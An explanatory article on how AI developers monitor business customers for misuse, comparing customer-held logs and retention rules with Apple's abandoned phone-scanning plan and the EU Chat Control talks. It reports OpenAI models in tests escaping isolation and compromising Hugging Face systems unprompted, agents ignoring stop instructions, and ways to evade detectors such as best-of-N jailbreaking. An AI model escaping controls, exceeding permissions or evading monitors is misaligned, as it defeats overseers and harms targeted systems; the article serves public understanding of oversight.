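# Who Sees AI Misuse When Safety Monitoring Runs on the Customer's Machines

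## How AI misuse is monitored and where the monitoring can run

AI developers check the prompts people send to their models, and the models' outputs and actions, for fraud, cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and other uses that their rules forbid. A developer here is the organisation that trained the model, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, or OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), anyone who breaks or circumvents the rules may lose access. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

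The monitoring works because requests pass through computers that the developer, or a cloud company working with it, controls. Many customers are uneasy about that. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle confidential material and want to keep the records of their AI use themselves. Some organisations want to run the model on their own machines, and some models are free for anyone to download. These cases raise the questions of who can still notice misuse and how an outsider could check that anyone is looking. People have argued for years over a similar proposal, software that scans private messages on phones. Critics objected that it runs on the owner's device, that it may come to be used for other purposes, and that a determined owner can disable it. All three objections are also relevant to AI.

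### The life of a monitored request

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company asks a hosted model to look for flaws in some code. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to the model's developer or a cloud provider, and the insurer's software reaches it over the internet through an application programming interface (API).

A detector checks the prompt almost at once. Detectors are software, often AI models themselves, that examine prompts, outputs or actions for signs of misuse. Anthropic calls its detectors classifiers and builds them from versions of Claude, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. To detect known images of child sexual abuse, the company uses a simpler method. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known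 material.

If a classifier flags possible misuse during a conversation, Anthropic can immediately steer the model away from producing, for example, working malware by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the answer altogether. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without using much computing power or interfering much with innocent work, which limits how thorough they can be and how readily they can flag conversations.

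The programmer gets an answer, and the exchange goes into a log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

Slower analysis of the log follows. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then examines the summaries together for problems across the whole account. This reveals conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda campaign made of individually harmless posts. Anthropic's analysts also compare an account's activity with typical patterns, follow hacker forums, and check their findings against outside reports.

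When a detector or a later analysis finds a suspicious pattern, it produces an alert, which may or may not include the underlying text. A person may then review the alert. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Under its mid-2025 procedure, only authorised employees could open flagged prompts and outputs, and they needed a secured workstation and a team manager's approval. These employees confirmed or corrected the software's classification, and Microsoft emailed the customer once they had confirmed enough abuse. Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" were exempt from this human review.

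Enforcement is the last step and ranges from a warning to closing the account. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and its legal obligations when choosing a penalty. Users can appeal.

### Why single-request checks fall short

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A person asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions might point to preparation for a cyberattack.

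Security staff routinely ask either question on its own, so a detector strict enough to stop both would also stop a great deal of defensive work, while a more lenient one would let the attacker through. Moving the threshold does not help, because only the combination is suspicious and no single request contains it. Even the combination is not proof, since a consultant the company hired to test its defences would ask the same things in the same order, so somebody has to find out who is asking and with whose permission.

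OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds other patterns that are visible only across related interactions: people repeatedly probing the safeguards, coordinating across accounts, or passing off a threat as routine research. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software, scatter the evidence further. In an operation that Anthropic documented in September 2026, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

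A monitor can connect Monday's question with Thursday's only if someone has stored Monday's. In Houze's example, storing only the detectors' results would not be enough, because neither question would have triggered a detector. Anthropic concluded that it had to store the content itself for a meaningful period, and in 2026 it introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model, including for business customers. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company said it expected the decision to be unpopular and to carry real commercial risk, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic presumably believes its own argument, since it accepted that risk. Still, the case for analysis across sessions rests on logic and a handful of incidents. When they announced their systems for it, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said how many attacks it catches that single-request checks miss.

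### From hosted models to open weights

Developers and customers have adopted several arrangements, which differ in how much of the customer's use the developer can see. The table lists them from most developer visibility to least.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who keeps prompts and outputs | What the developer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with retention | Developer's or cloud provider's computers | Developer or cloud provider, commonly for 30 days | Each request in passing, and the log afterwards |
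| Hosted, with customer-held logs | Developer's or cloud provider's computers | Customer, under its own encryption keys | Each request in passing; the log only through automated analysis |
| Hosted, with customer-held logs | Developer's or cloud provider's computers | Customer, under its own encryption keys | Each request in passing; the log only through automated analysis |
| Air-gapped copy of a closed model | Customer's computers, with no outside connection | Customer | Whatever the customer chooses to hand over |
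| Open weights | Any sufficiently powerful machine | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Nothing |

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement that the provider keeps no prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. Despite the name, the provider may still keep some data. Detectors still examine every request, and Anthropic keeps their results even for ZDR customers. It also reserves the right to store content where necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and for the reports that US law requires. Some functions don't qualify for ZDR. For example, OpenAI's batch service, which processes large sets of requests together, keeps a customer's data until somebody deletes it. In return for ZDR, customers must make sure that their users follow OpenAI's rules.

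Customer-held logs are a newer compromise between retention and ZDR. The customer controls the storage, and the provider's automated systems may analyse the records there, but its staff may not read them. OpenAI previewed such a system in August 2026, and Anthropic opened a public beta of its own in November. OpenAI can also require some customers to accept encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which human reviewers cannot access unless the law requires otherwise.

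A business can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude. For those customers, "the developer" in the last column of the table should read "the cloud provider".

The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. In an air-gapped deployment, the customer runs a copy of the model on a network with no outside connection, so no request reaches the developer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who has it and cannot stop misuse by closing an account.

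The provider loses the most control between the hosted arrangements and the air-gapped copy. While the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can examine a request before answering it and can refuse to serve a customer who will not accept monitoring. Once the model runs on somebody else's machine, the provider can no longer do either and has to rely on a contract or, with open weights, perhaps a licence.

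### Who takes part, and what each can do

A deployer is an organisation that runs a model or puts it to use. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. The wider sense used here also covers a bank that gives a model only to its own analysts. A deployer that buys access from a developer is the developer's customer. The customer's staff type prompts, and its clients, whom the developer has never met, may type them too.

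The cloud provider may host the model, the logs or both. The chip maker matters because some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which a remote party could use to check whether the monitoring is in place. Regulators can demand records or impose duties. The victims are the people and companies that would be harmed by an attack made with the model's help. They have no contract with anyone in the chain and may learn of the misuse only from the damage.

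In ordinary hosting with retention, one company holds nearly all the control over monitoring, which makes it easy to think of that control as a single thing. It consists of five powers:

1. choosing what the detector scans for;
2. running the detector;
3. holding the content, that is, the prompts and outputs;
4. receiving the alert;
5. acting on the alert.

Different parties can run the safeguards, store the conversations and receive the alerts. If a hospital uses Claude, which Anthropic trained, on Amazon Bedrock with customer-held logs, Amazon runs the safeguards. The hospital stores the conversations, and its security team can retrieve the alerts, which contain neither prompts nor responses. Microsoft has offered a different split on Azure, where a deployer could receive reports on which of its own users showed a pattern of abuse. The analysis relied on user details that the deployer sent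 with each request, so the deployer supplied part of the evidence for the reports it received.

After an alert, a developer can block a response or close an account, while an employer can cancel a password, question an employee or call the police. A developer that learns only the alert's category can still shut off the customer's access, but it has little basis for deciding whether it should unless the customer agrees to share more. Running a scan is also separate from choosing what to scan for, because a company may operate a detector faithfully but have no say over what someone else adds to the detector's list of targets.

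### Who the misuser is

An alert is much more useful when the person who receives it wants the misuse to stop. A customer clearly does when an outsider has stolen its credentials, because the customer is also a victim. A criminal who obtains a customer's API key, the secret code that identifies its requests, can run attacks at the customer's expense and under its name. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse Anthropic saw in 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

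An insider is someone with legitimate access who abuses it, such as an employee who uses the firm's model to write malware or a client who does so through the firm's app. Enterprises have long monitored their own staff for such abuse, and most would want to know about it. However, an employer may prefer to deal with the matter quietly, and an insider on the security team may be the one who opens the alert.

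The deploying organisation can also be the offender. Its managers may order the misuse, or the company may exist for that purpose. Alerts sent only to the customer would then reach only the offender. OpenAI has kept a power, called Safety Retention, that it could use on such a customer. After written notice, it can withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for particular models and let its staff read the content that classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The notice also gives a guilty customer time to move elsewhere. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their systems for customer-held logs, neither described a case of misuse by the enterprise customer itself, so it is hard to judge how common this is.

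An agent can also exceed its instructions without any human misusing it, for example by carrying on after its user has told it to stop, or by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database it has no permission to open. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, with safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that nobody had instructed them to target it. By November OpenAI was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers it uses for internal traffic, which are, in order, probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that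 investigates, and a human response. A customer's monitoring can check the same records for both criminals and runaway agents. An honest customer will usually want alerts about runaway agents most, since the agent may break into the customer's own database.

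## The dispute over scanning on phones

For years, email and social media companies have searched their servers for images of child sexual abuse. End-to-end encryption prevents such searches, because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys needed to read a message. With client-side scanning, software on the user's own device examines a photo or message before encryption, or after decryption, and reports any match to someone else. Police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for the technique since 2018, and in August 2021 Apple published a detailed design.

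### Apple's design, step by step

Apple meant the scanner to check only photos being uploaded from a phone to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. If a user turned iCloud Photos off, the scanner would not have checked any of their photos.

For each photo, the phone would first compute a fingerprint with an algorithm called NeuralHash. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which gives the same number to pictures that look alike, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. A photo keeps its number after slight cropping, resizing or conversion to black and white, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021). The method recognises copies of known pictures but cannot detect abuse in new ones.

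The phone would then compare the fingerprint with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple could not compile this database itself, because the only non-governmental body in the United States that may legally hold such images is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). It had to rely on child-safety organisations, and Apple (2021) acknowledged in a security review that one of them might supply fingerprints of other pictures, by mistake or under pressure. Apple would therefore accept only fingerprints that at least two organisations had submitted independently, from countries under different governments. The operating system would include the same encrypted database for every user in the world, so that Apple could not secretly give one person a different list. Apple would also publish a checksum of the database, which users could compare with the one on their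 own phone. Auditors could confirm that the database held only entries common to the organisations' lists.

The phone could not determine whether a photo matched, because Apple used private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the others. The phone would put the result, the photo's fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher", and upload the voucher with the photo. Some vouchers would be dummies, so that Apple could not count an account's matches while the total was low.

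Apple could open the matching vouchers only after an account had reached a threshold, which it expected to set at 30 matches. It planned to enforce this with threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces. With a threshold of 30, any 30 pieces are enough to rebuild the secret, but fewer reveal nothing about it.

The threshold of 30 matches guarded against mistakes. In Apple's tests, 100 million ordinary photos produced three false matches, but the company assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of five million photos would contain five false matches on average, and the chance of reaching 30 would still be below one in a trillion, the limit Apple set for wrongly flagging an account. This calculation treats false matches as independent accidents, so it does not cover someone who deliberately makes harmless pictures with the fingerprints of abuse images.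 Apple therefore planned to check the opened vouchers on its servers with a different hash.

Finally, an Apple employee would look at the low-resolution copies. If they showed abuse, the employee would close the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal.

### Why Apple withdrew the plan

Fortune (2021) reported that Apple postponed the launch within a month, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy groups objected that the same tool could search for other kinds of material. In December 2022 the company abandoned the scanner, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022), and on the same day it made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud Photos. The timing seems odd at first, because scanning on the phone makes most sense for a company that cannot read the photos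 on its own servers, and Apple dropped the idea just as it was becoming such a company.

Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained why Apple had dropped the plan in a letter to a child-protection group in August 2023. *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* (Pitz) reproduces the letter in full. Apple had concluded that the plan was "not practically possible to implement without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy" of its users. Neuenschwander wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search other kinds of content and other encrypted messaging systems. He also asked how users could be sure that nobody had turned a tool for one kind of surveillance on political activity or religion.

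In 2021 Apple had answered that question by promising to refuse all such requests. The letter mentions no failure of the cryptography and no demand from a particular government. It is therefore evidence that Apple had lost confidence in its ability to keep that promise, but it is little help in judging whether the cryptography worked. Apple kept a milder feature, Communication Safety, which warns children on their own devices about nude images and gives Apple no access to the content.

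### The case in "Bugs in Our Pockets"

In October 2021 the computer scientist Harold Abelson and thirteen co-authors, including several inventors of modern encryption, published *Bugs in our Pockets*. They found no design for client-side scanning that would give the police substantial benefits without undue risk to law-abiding people.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues object first to moving scanning from the company's server to the owner's device. Scanning on a server covers what users upload, and users accept the company's rules when they sign up. A phone also contains notes, drafts and pictures that its owner never meant to share. Apple's scanner would not have checked those, but the researchers thought a small change to the software could make it do so. Antivirus programs search private files too, and few people object. The journal version of the report, *Bugs in our pockets* (2024), answers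 that antivirus software protects the user, whereas client-side scanning acts against the user.

No technical barrier limits what can go on the list of targets, because software that compares fingerprints works the same way whatever the pictures show. The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that Apple could have found everyone who had copied Beeple's digital artwork *Everydays* just by adding it to the database. Landau (2021), one of the fourteen, warned in a short article with the same title as the report, *Bugs in Our Pockets*, that scanners could also be repurposed to look for sensitive political or business discussions. Apple's two-country rule was a policy that the company could drop under pressure and governments could defeat by colluding. The fourteen-author report asked what Apple would do with a list submitted jointly by Russia and Belarus.

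A phone maker can already put any code it likes into an update, so the possibility of misuse alone proves little. The premise is stronger as a claim about effort. Before a scanner exists, a company can tell a government that it has no such tool and that building one would be a huge and dangerous job. Once the scanner exists, the government only has to ask for a few more entries on its list of material to detect. Later experience with scanning systems is relevant to how often this happens, but the technical point does not depend on it.

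Outsiders also cannot properly audit the list. An auditor could have confirmed that Apple's database matched the overlap between the organisations' lists, but not that the fingerprints came from abuse images, because those images are illegal to possess. Apple relied on its reviewers to catch fingerprints of other images. If someone had secretly added a protest photo to the database, a reviewer would have seen a protest and filed no report, unless the reviewers were cooperating. This protects against a corrupt child-safety organisation, but only weakly against pressure on Apple itself, which employs the reviewers. If the detector uses machine learning, publishing the model for inspection could also let attackers recover some of the material used to train it.

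The scanner also adds a point of attack. It has access to private data, takes regular updates and can send reports, so a criminal or foreign agency that gained control of it could search many phones. China's Green Dam, a filter that the government required on new PCs from 2009, was so badly written that any website its users visited could take over their computers. An attacker might also frame someone by sending innocent-looking pictures that trigger a report. In August 2021, programmers extracted an early version of NeuralHash from Apple's software. Within 48 hours of its publication, others had made harmless pictures with matching fingerprints and released a toolkit for producing more. Apple planned to catch such pictures with its threshold, second hash and human review, but this protection depended on all three working.

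Finally, offenders can avoid the scanner. Under Apple's design, they could have switched off iCloud Photos, and if only one messaging app contained a scanner, they could use another. The people still being scanned would mostly be innocent.

A concern about cost underlies all five premises. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, according to *Bugs in our Pockets*, and this expense forces the police to choose their targets. A scanner on every phone makes searching cheap and removes the need for suspicion. The paper therefore calls such scanning bulk interception and argues that countries which prohibit bulk interception must prohibit it too.

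### The supporters' answer

The most substantial defence came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Levy was technical director of its National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis. They published a long paper, *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), and a shorter article setting out its argument. They wrote as experts and did not present their proposals as government policy.

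In *Is It Possible to Reconcile Encryption and Child Safety?*, Levy and Robinson (2022) started from what encryption would take away. They reported that NCMEC received 29.4 million reports from American platforms in 2021. It sent 102,842 of them to Britain's National Crime Agency, which referred 20,038 to local police. That year British police arrested or held voluntary interviews with more than 6,500 people over offences related to child abuse. Levy and Robinson admitted that they could not link individual reports to convictions. But they doubted that the usual alternative, software that looks only at who contacts whom, could replace the reports, because it would tell police that someone was probably doing something wrong without giving them the evidence to justify a search or an arrest.

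Levy and Robinson's best argument is that "client-side scanning" covers several situations, and that a weakness that ruins it in one may hardly matter in another. Evasion is an example. When two offenders exchange images, both have a motive to install a modified app that does not report them, and the officials conceded that this was a real problem. But when an adult tries to groom a child, the scanner can run on the child's phone, and the child has no reason to disable it. Levy and Robinson proposed a language model that would run entirely on that phone. If a conversation seemed to be heading towards abuse, the model would warn the child and suggest reporting it to a moderator. Nothing would leave the phone unless the child chose to send it.

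They proposed that child-protection organisations maintain one consistent list of targets, with cryptographic guarantees of its contents, public attestations and private audits. Harmless pictures can trigger a match, so they relied on several independent checks before any report to the police. They concluded that scanning could be safe in many situations, but wanted more research.

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of the fourteen authors, replied a few months later in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). Scanning for grooming means judging new text, which is much harder than recognising a known photo. Anderson reported that it was hard to get the error rate of software working from text alone much below 5 to 10 per cent. The grooming research that Levy and Robinson cited had not used real conversations between offenders and children. In one of its datasets, adults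 pretended to groom other adults, who were pretending to be child victims. People in the EU exchange about ten billion messages a day, so a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would produce a billion false alarms daily, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, but even a rate of 0.001 per cent would send 100,000 innocent messages a day to human reviewers.

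Anderson also thought that Levy and Robinson expected too much of those reviewers. A father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor, at a nurse's request. His phone uploaded the picture automatically, Google classified it as abuse and the police visited him. They cleared him, but Google did not restore his accounts. As for the benefits, Anderson estimated that the platforms' reports led to about 750 British prosecutions a year, under 3 per cent of the 27,233 prosecutions for indecent images in 2019.

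The two sides are closer than they appear on scanners that warn a device's owner. Anderson accepted that an alarm on the device under the user's own control "might well be lawful", though he doubted that a child who used it would find a moderator willing to help. He and his co-authors mainly opposed scanners that report on the owner. Levy and Robinson's most convincing example is a scanner that warns the owner, and its success does little to justify scanners that report on the owner.

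### The European proposal

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse. The proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, would have allowed the authorities to order the scanning of encrypted messages for text that suggests grooming as well as for images of abuse. Governments and the European Parliament have been negotiating over it since.

On 26 November 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed a negotiating position that dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Critics quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, said it would still press companies to scan "voluntarily", by rewarding those that did and penalising those that did not. By June 2026 negotiators were arguing over whether services might choose to scan all their users or should have to scan only suspects, as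 Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. In July the EU renewed the platforms' temporary permission to scan chats while talks continued, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that a sixth round of political talks on 29 September produced no agreement on private chats. Patrick Breyer, a prominent opponent of the law, welcomed the result. His *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026) credited public pressure and the Parliament's firm stance with preventing a deal to legalise mass scanning permanently.

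By late November the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about whether voluntary scanning of unencrypted content could extend to new images and grooming, and whether it should require specific targets and a judge's approval. Their next meeting was due on 8 December. The temporary rules run until 3 April 2028.

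The proposal to scan encrypted messages on people's phones has lost ground in Europe, at least for now. The remaining dispute is about what companies may search on their own servers, where they also do most of their AI monitoring.

### How business AI differs from a phone

The first difference is who owns the machine. Apple's scanner would have run on a phone that its user owned. A classifier that checks prompts to a hosted model runs on computers that the customer doesn't own. *Bugs in our Pockets* calls this server-side scanning. An air-gapped model is a mixed case, because the customer controls the computers but may have only a licence to use the model. A person who downloads open weights and runs them at home is in much the same position as the phone owner.

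Abelson and colleagues classified systems that fall between device and server, such as cloud backups and encrypted online storage, by their purpose. If people intend a system as a private space, it counts as a client, whoever owns the machine. By that test, customer-held logs seem more like a phone than their location in a data centre suggests. The provider's software has to enter the customer's own storage to search them. A company's private space has a weaker moral claim than a person's, since people don't record their private thoughts in a company's audit log. But the log may still contain a patient's medical history or a client's confession to a lawyer.

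A business also has more choice than a phone owner about whether to consent to monitoring. It can have its lawyers read the monitoring clause, ask for zero data retention, choose another supplier or run an open-weight model. A phone owner can only accept or decline standard terms, and a law requiring scanning on every phone would remove that choice. The critics give some weight to consent when they describe server-side scanning, so a clause that a company has negotiated should count for more.

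But the company consents on behalf of people who took no part in the negotiation. An employee whose manager requires the use of an AI assistant cannot strike out the clause, and a patient may not know that the hospital uses one. These people are nearly as exposed as the phone owner, and sending the alert to the employer instead of the police may not help them. *Bugs in our Pockets* states that its analysis holds no matter who receives the notification, and gives a child's parents as an example.

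Apple's plans for children's phones suggest ways to protect people who did not choose to be monitored. A parent could turn on warnings about nude images and, for a child under 13, ask to be told if the child went ahead and viewed one. Apple required that the child know when the feature was on and be able to back out at the warning without anyone finding out. An employer can copy the first rule by telling staff and clients what the software looks for and who receives the alerts, but it cannot safely copy the second because a dishonest employee would cancel every alert.

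The two cases also have different baselines, and much of the dispute over phones was about which baseline to use. Apple compared its design with scanning in the cloud and called it "significantly more privacy-preserving". The critics compared it with a phone that nobody scans. Levy and Robinson compared client-side scanning with the server searches that encryption was about to end.

For business AI, whether monitoring software on the customer's machines increases or reduces privacy depends on what the customer had before. If the provider already keeps the customer's text, moving to customer-held logs reduces what the provider's staff can read. A customer that had zero data retention gains a store of records that the provider's software can search. A firm that has run a model on its own machines and reported to no one would be monitored for the first time.

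### Which objections survive

The objection to scanning on the owner's device applies only weakly to ordinary hosting. It applies somewhat more when customers hold the logs, and largely applies when the model runs on the customer's own machines. Even then, critics are often wrong to say that the scanner acts against the owner. If a company's API key has been stolen, the detector protects the company much as antivirus software would, though it may not protect an employee who is being monitored. The legal argument against bulk interception is also weaker against monitoring under a private contract, because critics directed it at states. It would apply again if a government required every company to install a detector.

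The point about the list of targets applies almost unchanged to monitoring for AI misuse, where it is harder to answer. Apple's database had definite entries, and the checksum would have revealed any change to them. A detector for AI misuse is usually a model that judges new text, as a grooming detector does. Its owner can widen the search by retraining it or rewriting its instructions, with no new entry for a customer to notice. A large customer can insist on a contract that limits the purposes of the monitoring and can leave if the provider breaks it, but the customer's staff do not have that leverage.

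Detectors for AI misuse are easier to audit in one respect, because a provider can show a vetted expert samples of malware or fraudulent emails, whereas showing abuse images to an outsider would generally be a crime. Publishing the detector would still help attackers practise against it. A checksum is also less informative here than it would have been for Apple. It can confirm that two machines have the same detector, but it doesn't show which prompts the detector would flag.

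The added point of attack matters less on a provider's servers, where prompts already pass through in readable form, although stored logs give a thief more to steal. On a customer's machines the risk is real but smaller than on phones. Apple's scanner could have reached more than a billion devices. Many Android phones no longer receive security updates, while a bank has staff to install them. Air-gapped systems are harder because a detector that reports to the developer needs a way to send its reports out, and the customer chose the air gap to close off such routes.

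As Levy and Robinson argued for phones, whether offenders can avoid monitoring depends on who controls the machine. A thief with a stolen API key usually doesn't control the customer's computers, and neither does an ordinary employee, so a detector running there has a fair chance of catching both. A company that sets out to misuse its own copy of a model does control them, so it can avoid the detector, much as an offender with a modified app can avoid scanning on a phone.

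## Who holds the data, runs the detector and receives the alert

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each changed how they monitor business customers. Anthropic first required customers' conversations to be stored. Both companies then designed systems in which the customer keeps the records and the provider's software continues to read them.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. The first two, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can sell it more widely. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and Anthropic can extend it to later models of similar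 ability. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Anthropic introduced the rule to catch attacks spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic also cited state-sponsored espionage and campaigns that steal data and demand money for it.

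Espionage is a stronger reason to store the text than jailbreaking, because a patient spy can work for weeks without sending anything that a detector would flag. If the detectors flag most of the variations in a jailbreaking attempt, the series of flags reveals the attacker. Anthropic already kept detector results for ZDR customers, so it would not need the text to notice this, and it would hardly need a month.

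Under the rule, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged them, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its documentation. A customer could also limit the change to one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep ZDR in the others.

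### What customers objected to

The change was greatest for customers of Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses to sell access to models from several developers. With earlier Claude models, prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS, and Anthropic never saw them. To use Fable 5, customers had to select a setting that sent both to Anthropic (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026).

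Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this removed Bedrock's whole value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. He also complained that the setting went live in the same minute as the models, so security teams had no warning and no time to block it. A German practitioner wrote on Reddit, "This will be a deal breaker for us." Another commenter had an agreement with AWS that covered processing American patients' health data on Bedrock, but had no such agreement with Anthropic.

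Farris also raised the concern that US authorities could demand European customers' stored data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data held by American companies. These customers had already accepted some of that risk by using AWS, which is also American, but under zero retention AWS had no stored conversations to hand over.

The dispute on Bedrock became temporarily moot on 12 June, three days after the launch, when AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock on different terms.

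Regulated firms had more specific objections, which Anthropic described when it announced its new system in September. A firm that lets another company store its data has to notify its own clients, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. They accepted that a person should check what the software flagged, but that person had to be one of their own staff, with the right training and clearance. They were less opposed to monitoring itself, and some wanted help monitoring AI agents.

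Anthropic had an interest in presenting its customers as friendly to monitoring, but the complaints it listed closely resemble those that InfoQ had collected in June from people with no such interest. Some press reports oversimplified the legal problem. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, for instance, reported that storing proprietary data violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That law governs personal data, and it does not ban a supplier from keeping such data for 30 days. InfoQ more plausibly reported that each firm would have to amend its data-processing agreements and reassess its legal basis for every use of the models. This could take a large bank months.

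The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not a regulated firm, also stayed away. It tests AI models on private questions, and it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers. In the announcement OpenAI said, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

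The model still runs on OpenAI's side. The customer sends a prompt, OpenAI's existing detectors check that one exchange, and the model answers. The prompt and answer now also go into storage, where automated systems can examine them together with related exchanges. For ZDR customers, that storage is on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff have no copy of.

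If the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the conversation, even after an alert. A customer that disagrees can look up the exchange in its own records and appeal by sending OpenAI the relevant part.

This protects confidentiality until OpenAI makes a mistake. If it suspends a law firm whose lawyers were reading a client's malware for a court case, the firm may have to show OpenAI privileged material to regain access. The firm can refuse, but may then lose the model. The pressure this puts on customers depends on how often OpenAI acts on a category and a severity score alone, which OpenAI did not disclose.

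OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper alongside it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also reported. No such paper seems to have appeared by early December. Some of the questions it might answer are hard. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, listed trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

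### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported Anthropic's own change of plan. Anthropic confirmed the change on 1 September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), together with a new model, Fable 5.1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group of bank security chiefs. The group's members wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when, if ever, a human could look.

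EFS has three parts, and a customer can turn on each separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption under the customer's own keys, and fully automated review, with no Anthropic employee involved. With all three on, a request goes through these steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt to Claude, which runs on computers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud provider. Detectors check the request on its own, as they did under the older form of ZDR.
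2. Claude answers. The prompt and the answer go to the customer's cloud storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, as Pogorelec reported.
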